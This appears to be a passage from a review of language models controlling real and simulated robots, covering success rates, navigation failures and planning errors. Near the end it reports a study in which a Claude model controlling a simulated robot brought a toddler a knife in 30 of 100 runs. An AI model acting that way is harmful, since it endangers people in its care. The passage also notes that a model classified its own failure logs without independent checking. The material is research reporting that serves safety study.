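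The arrangement in the second row resembles SayCan's division of labour. It was the cheapest one that involved GPT-6 Astra, but it failed because the trained program was so weak that good subgoals could not make up for it. Checking each proposal before the robot moved, as a verifier between an agent and the world might, worked far better.

### Eight real robots

For the real robots, Cai and colleagues dropped the demonstrations because a new task in a home or factory usually comes without any. GPT-6 Astra had only a human-written briefing on details such as joint limits, camera positions and sometimes good places to grip. The researchers replaced the step limit with a time limit, normally 60 minutes. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged the result.

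The robots were three single arms, a pair of arms with grippers, a pair with fingered hands, two wheeled robots with arms and a humanoid.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with a single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug, on three different robots | 0 of 11 |
| Grasping with fingered hands, using grasps that a person had written out | 3 of 3 |
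| Grasping with the same hands, without written grasps | 0 of 3 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Picking up and dropping an object with the humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Turning, approaching and stopping with the humanoid | 3 of 3 |

Strikingly, one model could operate all eight without training on any of them. The counts are small, but the difference between rigid objects and plugs is too large to be due to chance.

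Retrying works much less well on physical robots than in simulation. When a gripper pressed against the table while folding thin cloth, the safety system shut the arm down, which usually ended the attempt. Two of the three plug attempts on one arm ended in a collision fault, which the model cannot clear itself. Repeated grasping also wears out the machine. The finger joints of one hand stalled under load and heated to 62 °C, and a wheeled robot's torso overheated, ending both of its attempts to collect flowers.

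A single pick-up attempt with the humanoid took more than an hour, and the model's reasoning accounted for about 90% of each run. Someone had to stand by with the emergency stop the whole time.

### Wrong turnings in simulated buildings

Navigation doesn't require a robot to grasp anything, so it shows more clearly how models choose a route. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models follow written directions through 100 routes in scanned buildings. They first posted the study in July 2026 and later added newer models. A model could request the view from a single forward-facing camera, move forward, turn left or right, and stop. It had no map, and it succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal in at most 500 moves.

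Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the models, averaging 83% and 82% over three runs, while a human tester with the same controls reached 94%. Opus 5.5 took 66 seconds and cost 14 cents on a typical route, compared with nearly four minutes and 70 cents for Claude Opus 5.

Opus 5.5 failed 18 of the 100 routes in one of its three runs. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed each failure from the log and the camera images.

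| What went wrong | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It chose the wrong object or opening | 7 | It took the first glass display case it saw for the "glass info panes" in the directions, and stopped there with 444 moves unused |
| It kept widening its search | 4 | It followed a red carpet through six rooms and stopped at the wrong fire extinguisher, 34 metres from the goal |
| It followed the right route but stopped in the wrong place | 5 | It stopped short of a bar counter, 3.03 metres from the goal |
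| Something blocked it without its knowledge | 2 | It stood at an open door for more than a hundred moves that had no effect |

The first two rows account for 11 of the 18 failures, and in all 11 the model made a wrong choice early and never corrected it. The model turned back in only three of the 18 runs, once with ten moves left. The right alternative was visible in 14 of the failed runs, so poor vision cannot explain much of this. The model ended every failed run by choosing to stop, not by running out of moves.

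It wasn't especially confident, either. In 15 of the 18 closing messages, it wrote that it could not confirm it had arrived. It had the doubt and hundreds of spare moves, and it rarely used one to settle the other. (Opus 5.5 itself did much of the log reading, in separate sessions, and no person checked the categories independently.)

This is the closest match to the failures on grids. In the text mazes, most first errors also came at junctions, and GPT-4o did much better once a program backed out of dead ends for it. Backtracking is harder to trigger in a building, because a wrong corridor in a palace leads to another plausible room instead of ending in a wall as it would in a maze.

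Some failures came from the controls. After every command, the program reported that the robot had made the requested moves, even if it had walked into a sofa. Unnoticed collisions occurred in 10 of the 18 failed runs. The same weakness appeared when Zhou and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 in charge of a four-legged robot. The model followed conditional instructions well, such as heading for one of two objects depending on whether a sum was correct. But it sometimes turned too early in a doorway and wedged the robot's hindquarters, which the camera could not see.

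### Maps, and routes planned from memory

Opus 5.5 might turn back more often if it had a map. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding a program that builds a map from the robot's cameras and depth sensor as it moves. With the map alone, Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.7% of the time, almost the same as without it. Adding a second program, which suggested places to walk to but let the model ignore them, raised success to 88.0%. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse with the map alone and slightly better with both.

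The amount of freedom the model had mattered more. Opus 5.5 solved 82% of the same routes on its own, but only 65% and 69% inside two existing navigation systems that call a language model at set points in a fixed procedure. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 did slightly better inside the systems than outside. Programs that controlled the order of work had also greatly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the ALFWorld household tests. Such programs may therefore help models that organise their work badly but hinder those that organise it well.

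Zhou and colleagues' agents could look around after every few moves. *Mind over Space* (Zhu, Ruan and colleagues, March 2026) tested models without that option. The models watched a video tour of a home, usually more than four minutes long, and then had to write down a map and a complete route from one place to another by way of landmarks. A simulator followed the route, which succeeded if it was passable and ended within a metre of the target.

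The nine models Zhu and colleagues compared produced a successful route 3.8% of the time on average. (One model's overall score of 0.6% looks like a misprint, since the model scored between 4% and 9% at every distance. Correcting it would raise the average to a little over 4%.) When they gave the models the true map, the average rose to only 11.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.8% to 13.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 3.9% to 13.9%.

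Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is spatial reasoning rather than perception. Their result shows that better perception would not be enough. But their "true map" lists regions, landmarks and objects with coordinates, and has no separate entry for walls or for which rooms connect. A planner using this map could still send the robot through a wall. Language models did much better in text mazes when the prompt listed the connections between cells, so a map in that form might have helped more.

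Training helped far more than the map did. Zhu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 21,000 examples of the same task, and it succeeded on 38.0% of routes from video and 38.9% with the true map. Unlike the other models, it had been trained on many examples of the required format.

The gap between 4% here and more than 80% for Zhou and colleagues' best agents has several causes. The models in *Mind over Space* were older, had to end within one metre of the goal instead of three, and could not see when a step had gone wrong. Opus 5.5 failed mainly on routes where it could have seen such an error but did not.

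### The newest models and a simulated humanoid

In November 2026, after a preview with a physical robot arm, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks. For each task, a model has five practice attempts and may keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms, with partial credit for progress.

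OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, with 43 full successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7, with 41.

Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

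Putting one dish in a rack doesn't require a long plan. The abacus task requires more thought, because the model has to work out the sum before it moves a bead. Difficulty here seems to depend much more on what the hands have to do than on the number of decisions, although we can't tell poor handling from poor vision by the scores alone. The cart task is an exception, since it requires a precise fit, and it suggests that practice can overcome some contact problems when the simulator allows it.

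These results may not last, because progress has been fast. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best program in August 2026 could do a quarter of the tasks reliably (in at least four out of five attempts). By late November it was 43%. Playground calculates that if the pace holds for a year, the best program will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, in minutes and for about $12 each. That is a long extrapolation from three months of progress, and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

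### Which failures are failures of planning

Cai and colleagues also built a simulated flat that keeps running while the model thinks. They gave GPT-6 Astra ordinary requests, such as making breakfast, and no demonstrations. They describe only a handful of runs, but these help distinguish the kinds of failure.

In one case, the model watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds. By the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg had charred. The plan's only fault was that it came too late. The grid tests could not have revealed this fault, because a maze does not change while the model works out its moves.

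Contact failures also have no equivalent on a grid, because moving to the next cell requires no alignment or grip. "Insert the plug" is a single action in any plan, so a model could plan the task perfectly and still score 0 out of 11.

Some failures come from errors in perception. In a RoboDojo attempt, GPT-6 Astra saw a mug's handle overlap with a peg in the camera image and concluded that the mug was hanging on it, but the mug ended up on the table. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking made similar errors in Sokoban when it applied the right rule from a misread position. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that such errors can be dangerous. They tested five Claude models in everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they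 controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

Unlike a player looking at a picture of a board, a robot can move a camera to get a better view. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with a single arm, the mouth of the vase was out of the wrist camera's view, and the flower fell beside the vase. With two arms, the model moved the free one until its camera had a clear view, then completed the task. Human operators rarely move an arm for this purpose when they record demonstrations, since they can see the vase themselves.

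The failures that speed, contact and perception don't explain look much more like the planning failures on grids and in Blocksworld. While making breakfast, GPT-6 Astra pulled the fridge open and held the door with one arm, which put the door between its other arm and the bacon. It let go to reach in, and the door swung shut. It had planned for the hand and the handle but not for where the body had to stand, which also determines whether a Sokoban player can push a box. In a RoboDojo attempt, it stored a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand, then pulled them off while adjusting one earpiece. Blocksworld planners similarly undo finished parts of a goal, but they do so because of the order of their actions, whereas the headphones came off partly because of a clumsy movement.

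The spilled liquid resembles a Sokoban deadlock less closely. Neither can be undone, but a Sokoban player can avoid a deadlock by looking far enough ahead, because every push has a predictable result, whereas the cup tipped over by accident. A better plan might have included steadying the cup first, but preventing every spill would have required better handling.

Tests that define success by the final state alone can miss mistakes made during a run. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened the fridge to put away some milk, then started carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. The door was closed by the end of the run, so such a test would have found nothing wrong. Cai and colleagues propose scoring the whole run, with rules such as closing an open fridge within a minute.
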